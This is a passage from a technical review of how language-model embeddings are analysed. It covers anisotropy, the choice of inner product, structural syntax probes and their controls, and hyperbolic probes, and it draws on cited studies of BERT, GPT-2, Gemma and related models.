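Cosines and distances between raw vectors treat every coordinate alike, regardless of how the network uses it. A coordinate with much larger values than the rest can determine which vectors look similar even if the network hardly uses it. Researchers therefore have to justify their choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Much of the evidence on word senses relies on the ordinary dot product.

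### Vectors in a narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. Of all the layers in BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2, only ELMo's input layer came close to 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers use the term anisotropy for this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone.

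A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. If two occurrences of a word have a similarity of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, they are less alike than random words usually are. Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's average similarity between random words before comparing layers, and found that occurrences of the same word become less alike in higher layers. The most variable words included "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses, so variation in a word's vectors reflects more than its number of senses.

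Ethayarajh also reported that one static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. This figure does not fit its stated definition, the share explained by the first component of the word's vectors. For vectors of equal length, that share is at least their average cosine, so it should be at least 60% in the middle layers of GPT-2, but the uncorrected figure was about 30%. The calculation probably subtracted each word's mean vector first, which removes the part that a static vector would capture.

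### A few dimensions dominate

The cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub> / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this to calculate how much each dimension contributes to anisotropy, based on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dominant dimensions and checked how much of the variation in similarity between pairs they could still predict. They did the same for ordinary distances, removing the dimensions with the highest variance. The table shows the results after removing one dimension from BERT-base and three from GPT-2.

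| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimensions | Cosine variation still explained | Distance variation still explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| BERT, layer 7 | 0.34 | 72% | 39% | 98% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 43% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 0.47 | 72% | 71% | 4% |
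| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 35% | 97% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 23% | 33% |

A single dimension accounts for most of BERT's anisotropy, and from the middle layers on it also determines most of the differences in cosine similarity. BERT's distances depend much less on this dimension, except in layer 11. In the decoder-only GPT-2, even distances can depend almost entirely on three dimensions.

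The values in such dimensions can be very large. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The dominant dimensions often respond to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position is above 0.99.

An invented example shows how a large shared coordinate distorts comparisons. Suppose a model gives four words these vectors:

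- cat: (18, 1, 1)
- dog: (22, 1, 1)
- tax: (18, −1, −1)
- debt: (22, −1, −1)

The last two coordinates separate animals from finance, and the first has nothing to do with meaning. The table compares "cat" with a related and an unrelated word. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean (here 20, 0 and 0) and divides by its standard deviation (2, 1 and 1).

| Comparison | Raw | Mean subtracted | Standardised |
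|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cat and dog | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cosine, cat and tax | 0.99 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Distance, cat and dog | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Distance, cat and tax | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Raw cosines make all the words look alike, and raw distances put "cat" closer to "tax" than to "dog". Subtracting the mean removes the large offset but leaves the first coordinate with the largest variance, so "cat" still looks more similar to "tax" than to "dog". Only standardising puts "cat" closer to "dog" by both cosine and distance.

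Timkey and van Schijndel found the same in real models. They averaged each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences, then compared the cosine similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. Standardising improved the match in all models and layers except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions have especially high variance. After standardising, later layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers, so the apparent loss of word meaning towards the output was largely an artifact of measuring cosine similarity on raw vectors. Because the test averages over contexts, it doesn't show whether standardising also helps to separate the senses of one word.

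A dimension can dominate cosine similarity yet have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and found that removing the ones that dominated similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect on the predicted words. This mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

Anisotropy also depends on where one measures angles from. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai et al., 2021) reports isolated clusters that are isotropic inside. The vectors in a cluster far from the origin all point in roughly the same direction from the origin, although they may spread evenly around the cluster's centre.

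### Which BERT findings are at risk

Raw cosine comparisons are the most sensitive to the choice of inner product. They include Garí Soler and Apidianaki's average similarities for words with one or several senses, and Coenen and colleagues' experiment of joining two sentences with "and". If a shared coordinate adds the same amount to a word's similarities with both senses, their ratio moves towards 1, but the larger similarity stays larger. The error rates in Coenen and colleagues' experiment are therefore more trustworthy than the mean ratios.

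However, the table may overstate the risk for word senses, because its random pairs include full stops and first tokens. Mid-sentence occurrences of a word such as "die" may differ little along the dominant dimension.

The structural probe is much safer because it learns its own inner product, *A* = *B*<sup>T</sup>*B*. Any offset that all words share cancels when two vectors are subtracted, and *B* can shrink a dimension whose variance is unhelpful. If an invertible matrix *M* transforms all the vectors, a probe with the matrix *BM*<sup>−1</sup> gives exactly the same distances. Standardising can therefore make training easier, but it can't change the best fit a linear probe can reach.

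Anisotropy also does not explain why parts of speech need so few dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas point out that the control tasks used the same anisotropic vectors and needed far more dimensions.

### An inner product from the output vocabulary

The choice of inner product came up again when Park and colleagues tried to define what it means for concepts to have directions. They start from the last step of a language model, which assigns a word *y* after a text *x* the probability

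P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*)<sup>T</sup>γ(*y*)).

Here λ(*x*) is the last layer's vector for the text, and γ(*y*) is the output vector the model stores for the word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the transposed inverse of *A* leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the angles between the γ vectors. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which inner product is correct. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

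Park and colleagues therefore add the principle that causally separable concepts should have perpendicular directions. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

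To find such an inner product, suppose that a *d*-dimensional space has *d* mutually separable concepts. Let the columns of a matrix *G* be the directions of these concepts among the output vectors, and let *M* be the matrix of the inner product.

1. The directions should be perpendicular and have length 1, so *G*<sup>T</sup>*MG* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. It follows that *M*<sup>−1</sup> = *GG*<sup>T</sup>.
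2. Park and colleagues prove that *M* turns a concept's direction among the output vectors into the vector one must add to λ to change that concept alone. These steering vectors are the columns of *MG*.
3. They assume that a randomly drawn vocabulary word's scores along two steering vectors are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This makes *G*<sup>T</sup>*M* Cov(γ) *MG* a diagonal matrix, *D*<sup>−1</sup>, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors.
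4. Inserting *M* from the first step gives Cov(γ) = *GD*<sup>−1</sup>*G*<sup>T</sup>. If *D* is the identity matrix, the right-hand side equals *M*<sup>−1</sup>, so *M* = Cov(γ)<sup>−1</sup>.

In practice, one whitens the output vectors by multiplying them by Cov(γ)<sup>−1/2</sup>, then uses ordinary cosines. Unlike standardising, whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction.

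In the last step of the derivation, Park and colleagues choose *D* for convenience, since they have no principle for setting its *d* free values. The proof also requires as many mutually separable concepts as the model has dimensions, which is 4,096 for the Llama 2 model they used. They tested 27 concepts, some of them closely related.

Most pairs of these concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, but under it the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts. In the newer Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product did not capture the relations between concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did. Whether raw cosines are usable can therefore depend on the model.

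### What near-perpendicular directions prove

Later work has adopted this inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. But whitening may produce values near zero for almost any two concepts.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, make this objection to Park and colleagues and to a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The follow-up reports that in Gemma 2B the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Golechha and colleagues got the same pattern with categories made of random objects, and also with random, untrained output vectors.

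They explain this with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", a kind of blegg. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the blegg vector has an inner product of 1/3 both with the lant vector and with itself. It is therefore perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to "lant", although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, for which this particular result fails.)

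A real vocabulary has more tokens than the model has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But in high dimensions, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of 1/√*n* in *n* dimensions, or 0.022 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, so small cosines between separable concepts are weak evidence. Overlaps between related concepts are more informative, because random directions would not produce them.

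Golechha and colleagues also object that joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. One of the follow-up's authors replied in the comments on an earlier post, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*. The reply explained that the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy, and that the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22 when an estimated vector was used. That cosine means the two are not perpendicular, but they still don't point in opposite directions.

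The same reply describes three new baselines for the hierarchy result:

- With a random category in place of the true parent, the step from parent to child was no longer perpendicular to the parent.
- With shuffled output vectors, it stayed perpendicular as long as the child's words were also among the parent's words.
- When the researchers estimated parent and child from separate words, the shuffled vectors lost the pattern and the real ones kept it.

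Lee and colleagues consider the first baseline nearly trivial. If *m* is the vector for "mammal" and *r* is an unrelated vector, *m* and *r* are almost perpendicular anyway, so the inner product of *m* − *r* with *r* is about −‖*r*‖², which can't be zero. They think the objection has weakened the evidence for perpendicular concepts.

The third baseline is harder to dismiss. For the step from "animal" to "mammal" to be perpendicular to "animal", the mammal vector must contain the whole animal vector as a component. Shared words guarantee this in the toy example, but separate words do not. The result is therefore evidence that the output vectors share an animal component, but not that separable concepts are perpendicular in general.

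Such a component could arise from word co-occurrence, without a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear together more often. From this, they prove that static word2vec vectors should separate broad categories along their main axes of variation and finer ones along later axes. In a small hierarchy of organisms, plants split from animals first, and birds from fish later. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Random vectors would not show it, since all pairs would be about equally similar.

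### Labels or output scores

Contextual embeddings are on the λ side of the model's formula, so the causal inner product transforms them by Cov(γ)<sup>1/2</sup> instead of its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this transformation as one of two options for activations; the other is to leave them unchanged. The squared distance between two texts becomes

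(λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Cov(γ) (λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>).

This has the same form as the structural probe's distance, with Cov(γ) in place of *B*<sup>T</sup>*B*. It equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between each word's scores for the two texts. A coordinate in which all output vectors are nearly equal gets almost no weight, however large its values in λ, because it changes all the scores by nearly the same amount. This metric can give little weight to dimensions that dominate the cosine but hardly affect the predictions.

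| Method | Matrix that defines distance | What determines it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Diagonal, 1/variance of each coordinate | Spread of the vectors | Any layer |
| Structural probe | *B*<sup>T</sup>*B* | Annotated syntax trees | The layer used in training |
| Causal inner product, for λ | Cov(γ) | Output vocabulary vectors | Last layer |

The structural probe's metric can be tested on how well it predicts tree distances in new sentences, but a different set of labels would give a different metric. The output metric needs no labels and is directly connected to the model's predictions. However, it weights differences by their effect on word scores, and nothing in its derivation implies that it would recover a syntax tree.

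Even with a well-chosen metric, we still have to decide which vectors to compare. Garg and colleagues prove that the direction representing a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it. They can rule this out only by requiring both vectors to have lengths close to 1, so the angle between two feature directions is hard to interpret without knowing the vectors' lengths.

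## Does the probe read the syntax or learn it?

The structural probe learns its inner product from annotated trees, so part of its score could come from those annotations rather than from BERT. The probe might memorise how particular words or word pairs attach. It might rely on word order, since nearly half the edges in English trees join adjacent words. It might also have enough capacity to learn parsing from any vectors that identify the words and their positions. Researchers have tested these explanations by replacing the labels, the network, the probe's training objective, the words in the test sentences or the text used for pretraining.

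### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced random-label control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hernandez and Andreas later applied this kind of task to BERT. In the part-of-speech version, each word gets a fixed tag drawn at random from 45, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition everywhere it appears. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

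The table shows results for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe has a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags but 21.6 on random ones. If a probe can memorise most of the vocabulary, its accuracy on the real task doesn't show whether it did so there. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on real tags and raises selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not make these probes more selective.

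In the control for syntactic heads, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The structural probe's closest relative in this experiment is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Ah*<sub>*j*</sub>. The same product appears when one expands the structural probe's squared distance:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Ah*<sub>*i*</sub> + *h*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Ah*<sub>*j*</sub> − 2*h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>*Ah*<sub>*j*</sub>.

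The bilinear probe scored 89.0 on real heads and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on real heads. These figures don't carry over directly to the structural probe, because its matrix *A* has to be symmetric and can't produce negative distances, while the bilinear probe can use any matrix.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe scores well by memorising single words. It does not show whether the probe has memorised pairs such as "drink" and "coffee", because each word's random label is independent of the other words in the sentence. The control should randomise whatever the probe might exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes reasoning steps in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, assigns random labels to positions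 in the reasoning chain instead of to words, because position was the likely shortcut.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for the control only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control measures the probe alone, since it also depends on how easily each word can be identified from the network's vectors. The paper's own prompting method reached 74% accuracy on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

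Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity also depends on which layer the vectors come from. A linear probe tags slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from its first (96.6 against 97.2), but its selectivity is higher (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammatical information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative to selectivity that does not require tuning the probe's size.

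### Untrained networks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But Hewitt and Liang got a selectivity of 20.6 from a recurrent layer with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's trained input vectors. A linear probe on this layer identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, although the layer had learned nothing about context.

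Random encoders score well because they keep most of the information in their input. Many words have one usual part of speech, and the input vectors already reflect it. A random recurrent layer also carries traces of the surrounding words into each vector. These traces tend to fade with distance, so neighbouring words have related vectors, and a probe can use this to estimate roughly how far apart two words are. This probably explains why Hewitt and Manning's random contextualiser beat the left-to-right chain.

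A trained network and an untrained one of the same design differ only in pretraining, so the gap between their probe scores cannot be explained by the probe's capacity or by word order, which is available to both networks. Associations between words could still explain it, because a network can learn those in pretraining as well as syntax.

Hewitt and Manning tested an untrained counterpart of ELMo but not of BERT. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) includes one for multilingual BERT. Its probe uses one matrix for tree distances and another for the type of relation, which together give directed trees. The table shows how often the probe correctly identified a word's head and relation in English.

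| Vectors | Correct head | Correct relation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, middle layers | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| Trained input layer alone | 45.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained input layer, other layers random | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| Everything random | 37.8% | 58.4% |

In the last row, the vectors are little more than arbitrary codes for words and positions, so the probe must have learned from the treebank how to find 37.8% of the heads, about half as many as it finds with the trained network. Pretraining the layers above the input accounts for another 32.3 points, the difference between the first and third rows. Relations depend less on context than heads do, since the input layer alone reaches three quarters of the trained network's score for relations.

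### The same matrix trained as a parser

A probe's score also depends on its training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a parser with the same form of matrix and the same number of parameters as the structural probe, yet the parser's UUAS for English was 11.1 points higher. For each sentence, the parser's loss is the total predicted distance along the true tree's edges minus the total length of the minimum spanning tree under the current predictions. The loss is zero when the true tree is already the shortest, even if the predicted distances are inexact.

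On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the probe in seven of nine languages, but a lower distance correlation in all nine. The languages were Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish.

Both results can be right, as the earlier example "Cats we fed slept" shows. Its tree is a chain from "we" through "fed" and "cats" to "slept". Suppose a probe predicts a squared distance of 1 for each of the three edges, 2 between "fed" and "slept", 3 between "we" and "cats", and 2.5 between "we" and "slept". The minimum spanning tree is correct, so the UUAS is 100%. But the probe places "slept" closer to "we" than "cats" is, which is the wrong order, so the distance correlation for "we" is 0.5.

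Counting edges in the reconstructed tree, instead of using the predicted distances, would correct this error. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues did this for both methods, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend UUAS as the better-understood measure. But Hewitt and Manning claimed that one inner product gives approximate distances between all pairs of words. The original correlation is more relevant to that claim because it uses the predicted distances, which counting edges discards.

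Both methods had the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the 11.1-point difference. Changing the loss changed the score without changing BERT, so UUAS can't be a direct measure of how much syntax BERT contains. The comparison doesn't settle whether either method learned its syntax from the treebank. One reviewer objected that the parser's loss imposes tree structure. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, represented as distances.

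### Sentences without meaning

If a probe links "drink" to "coffee" because their meanings are related, it should fail when the words have no meaning. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They added regular endings by rule to invented one-syllable words that looked plausible as English, which gave 1,361 word forms. They then randomly substituted these for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same grammatical form in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank. They kept function words and any word without a match, so the syntax trees were unchanged.

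They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on the normal and nonsense versions of the test set, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a later encoder of the same design) and GPT-2. For the matrix trained as a parser, UUAS was 15.4 points lower on nonsense, on average. Chervenak, in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, reads BERT's scores from their chart as 78.9 on normal sentences and 67.1 on nonsense, a drop of 11.8, so RoBERTa and GPT-2 must have lost about 17 points on average. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined static word vectors with position vectors, and all three models stayed above the baselines.

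The structural probe did worse. Its strongest baseline always predicted the most typical tree for a sentence's length, regardless of its words. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the left-to-right chain's 0.584. The leads were small even on normal sentences because typical trees are easy to guess. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that five words can form only 125 undirected trees without labels, but more than a billion if each edge has a direction and one of 36 labels.

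BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead can't come from memorised pairs of content words, since most of those words were gone, but it could still come from word order, function words and word endings. English marks its syntax with endings and function words, so whether using them counts as syntax or as a shortcut is partly a matter of definition.

The drop is harder to interpret than the remaining lead. One could expect a drop even with a good probe, because the model itself has to process words it has never seen, and a probe can't recover a tree that the model failed to build. Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the probes may be at fault rather than the models, and they draw no conclusion about BERT's knowledge of syntax. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense too, but had too few invented words.

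A technical choice probably made the problem worse. When a model split a word into pieces, the probe used only the first piece's vector, whereas Hewitt and Manning had averaged the vectors of all the pieces. Invented words are especially likely to be split. In BERT, the first piece's vector can still reflect an ending such as "-ed", but in GPT-2 it can't, because the ending comes later.

Using real words in senseless combinations avoids much of this problem. Arps and colleagues replaced each content word with another that had occurred elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, "Talked to Craig and the Court today" became "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday". In English, the share of heads predicted correctly from multilingual BERT fell by only 3.8 points, from 74.2%. Across Arabic, English, French,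 German and Russian, the drop was between 3.2 and 7.3 points for multilingual BERT and between 5.4 and 12.6 points for a multilingual decoder-only model.

Some of this loss may not come from how BERT encodes meaning. The completely random network, which encodes no meanings, also lost 2.9 points in English, presumably because of what the probe had learned about particular words in the treebank. Preserving the grammar also matters. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements by part of speech alone, without checking their grammatical relations, the English score was another 4.4 points lower.

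However, Chervenak found a much larger drop with real words. From ten altered versions of each sentence, the study selected the one whose content words were least associated with one another. On 500 such sentences, the structural probe's UUAS fell from 76.4 to 52.4, close to the left-to-right chain's 48.9 in Hewitt and Manning's table. The study kept only sentences to which an ordinary parser still assigned the original structure, so they contained enough information for parsing.

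The two studies used different treebanks and probes, so word associations may not explain the whole difference. Choosing weakly associated words may also favour rare ones, which BERT represents less reliably. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, a word's predictability had little effect on whether their probes recovered its links. But a sentence in which every content word is out of place is a harder case than one with a single surprising word. Word associations could thus account for anywhere from a few points of the probe's advantage over word order to most of it.

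### Models trained on shuffled text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) altered the training text rather than the test sentences. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. Such a model can learn which words occur together but should learn little about their order. For other versions, they kept blocks of up to four words intact. They trained another on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words occur together.

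They then trained probes to find each word's head, using small parsers rather than structural probes. As a comparison without a trained probe, they hid a verb and checked whether the model gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb.

| Pretraining text | Linear probe, Web Treebank | Linear probe, Penn Treebank | Non-linear probe, Penn Treebank | Correct verb form |
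|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.3 | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled in blocks of up to four words | 65.6 | 66.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 56.2 | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 65.7 | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

Shuffling in blocks hardly affects the probes' scores, but the model's accuracy at choosing verb forms drops by 24 points. The probe scores therefore don't reflect a large loss of grammatical ability. Most edges are short, so a model that has learned only local word order can provide nearly all the information a probe needs to score well. The verb test also has limits, since on a similar test set with randomly substituted words, the normal model scored 68.7, about the same as most of the shuffled models.

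On the Penn Treebank, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences does no better than the one trained on random words. Information about which words occur together evidently did not help these probes, which is evidence that word associations are not the main source of their scores. Normal word order in pretraining raised the linear probe's score by about 9 points. The Web Treebank result for random words is less reliable because it has a standard deviation of 7 points over three training runs.

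Shuffling also removes less information than it seems to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a linear classifier on 2,000 examples to tell which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. It was right 66% of the time with vectors from the fully shuffled model, 82% with the normal model and 50% with a model that had no information about position. One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and the model could still learn which positions are adjacent.

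Ravishankar and colleagues also probed for heads at different linear distances. The fully shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words.

This helps interpret the UUAS of 9.3% that Vigneaux and colleagues reported for the structural probe on a shuffled model. If a linear map could have extracted word position from that model's vectors, the probe should have recovered at least the left-to-right chain, which scores almost 50%. The vectors apparently contained no word order that the probe could use, so its low score is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the probe can learn to parse. Hewitt and Manning's random contextualiser is a stricter control because its vectors do contain word order.

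## Curved, kernel and information-theoretic probes

Some researchers changed the structural probe's distance measure to look for syntax that the original would miss. Others questioned whether probes should be restricted at all, since an unrestricted probe could recover the tree from any vectors that identify the sentence.

### Distances in a curved space

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known alternative, which moves the probe's output from flat space to hyperbolic space, where the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius. Trees grow in a similar way, since a tree with *b* branches at every node has *b*<sup>*h*</sup> nodes at depth *h*, as Alvarado (2026) notes in *What Survives Composition?*, a survey of hyperbolic neural networks. If nodes at depth *h* lie at a distance proportional to *h* from the root, a flat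 space of *d* dimensions has room for only about *h*<sup>*d*</sup> of them at a fixed spacing.

Distances between branches also behave more like distances in a tree. The table shows two words moving away from the root at right angles to each other.

| Distance of each word from the root | Flat distance between them | Hyperbolic distance | Route through the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 2 |
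| 2 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 9.31 | 10 |

When two points are far from the root and on different branches, the shortest hyperbolic path between them is almost as long as the path through the root, which is the only path in a tree.

The Poincaré probe predicts a tree distance in four steps:

1. A matrix *P* turns the contextual embedding *h* into a vector *v* = *Ph* of 64 numbers.
2. The exponential map, exp<sub>0</sub>(*v*) = tanh(‖*v*‖) *v*/‖*v*‖, keeps the direction of *v* but squeezes its length below 1. The result is a point in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1.
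3. A second matrix *Q* moves the points within the ball, using the hyperbolic counterpart of matrix multiplication.
4. The predicted tree distance between *x* and *y* is the square of their hyperbolic distance, 2 artanh ‖(−*x*) ⊕ *y*‖, where ⊕ is the ball's version of addition. Since artanh grows without limit as its input approaches 1, the edge of the ball is infinitely far away.

Chen and colleagues call *Q* theoretically redundant and keep it for numerical stability. Multiplying by *Q* inside the ball means undoing the exponential map, multiplying the flat vector by *Q* and applying the map again, so the result is exp<sub>0</sub>(*QPh*). The probe is therefore one linear map followed by a new distance formula. Unlike distance in the structural probe, which depends only on the difference between two transformed vectors, distance in the Poincaré probe also depends on their position, because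 the same sideways step counts as longer when the words are farther from the centre.

Chen and colleagues trained their probe on the Penn Treebank and compared it with Hewitt and Manning's results.

| Vectors | UUAS, flat | UUAS, curved | Distance correlation, flat | Distance correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, input layer | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
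| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The curved probe gains about four points on BERT-base and on layer 16 of BERT-large but nothing on vectors without context, so the gains do not come simply from the probe being a better parser. When Chen and colleagues made it a parser by adding a recurrent layer, its UUAS on ELMo's input layer rose to 74.1. The curved probe's gains on BERT were larger for long sentences and for edge types that tend to span many words.

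### Is curvature responsible?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the flat probe underestimates BERT because Euclidean space represents trees poorly. But the structural probe uses squared distances, and Euclidean space has this problem only with ordinary distances.

Squaring also weakens the argument that hyperbolic space has more room. Because the Poincaré probe squares its distances, a word *h* edges away belongs at hyperbolic distance √*h*. The circumference of a circle with that radius grows roughly like *e*<sup>√*h*</sup>, more slowly than the number of nodes in a full tree. For a word nine edges away, the radius is 3, and a hyperbolic circle of that radius is only 3.3 times as long as a flat one.

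The extra room in curved space helps when there are few dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained a curved probe and a flat probe, each to predict distances and depths together. With two dimensions, the curved probe reached a UUAS of 40.5 on BERT-base and the flat probe 24.3. With many dimensions, the scores were 78.2 and 73.8. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern for hierarchical data in general, where hyperbolic representations often do better in low dimensions but flat ones can match or beat them in higher dimensions. A flat probe with 64 rows has enough dimensions for the trees of most sentences.

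In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that separates curvature from non-linearity. They gave a flat probe two matrices and applied a simple non-linear function to each coordinate after the first matrix and before the second.

| UUAS | Flat, linear | Flat, ReLU | Flat, sigmoid | Flat, tanh | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
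| ELMo, input layer | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |

On BERT, every non-linear flat probe does at least as well as the Poincaré probe. All four non-linear probes have a distance correlation of 0.88, against 0.84 for the linear probe, so the gain does not require curvature. In the Poincaré probe's favour, it showed no improvement at ELMo's input layer, whereas the non-linear flat probes gained about three points there, probably because they learned a little more from the treebank.

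The rise in both scores is still evidence that a non-linear probe can recover some syntax that the structural probe misses. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser, by contrast, raised UUAS but lowered the distance correlation.

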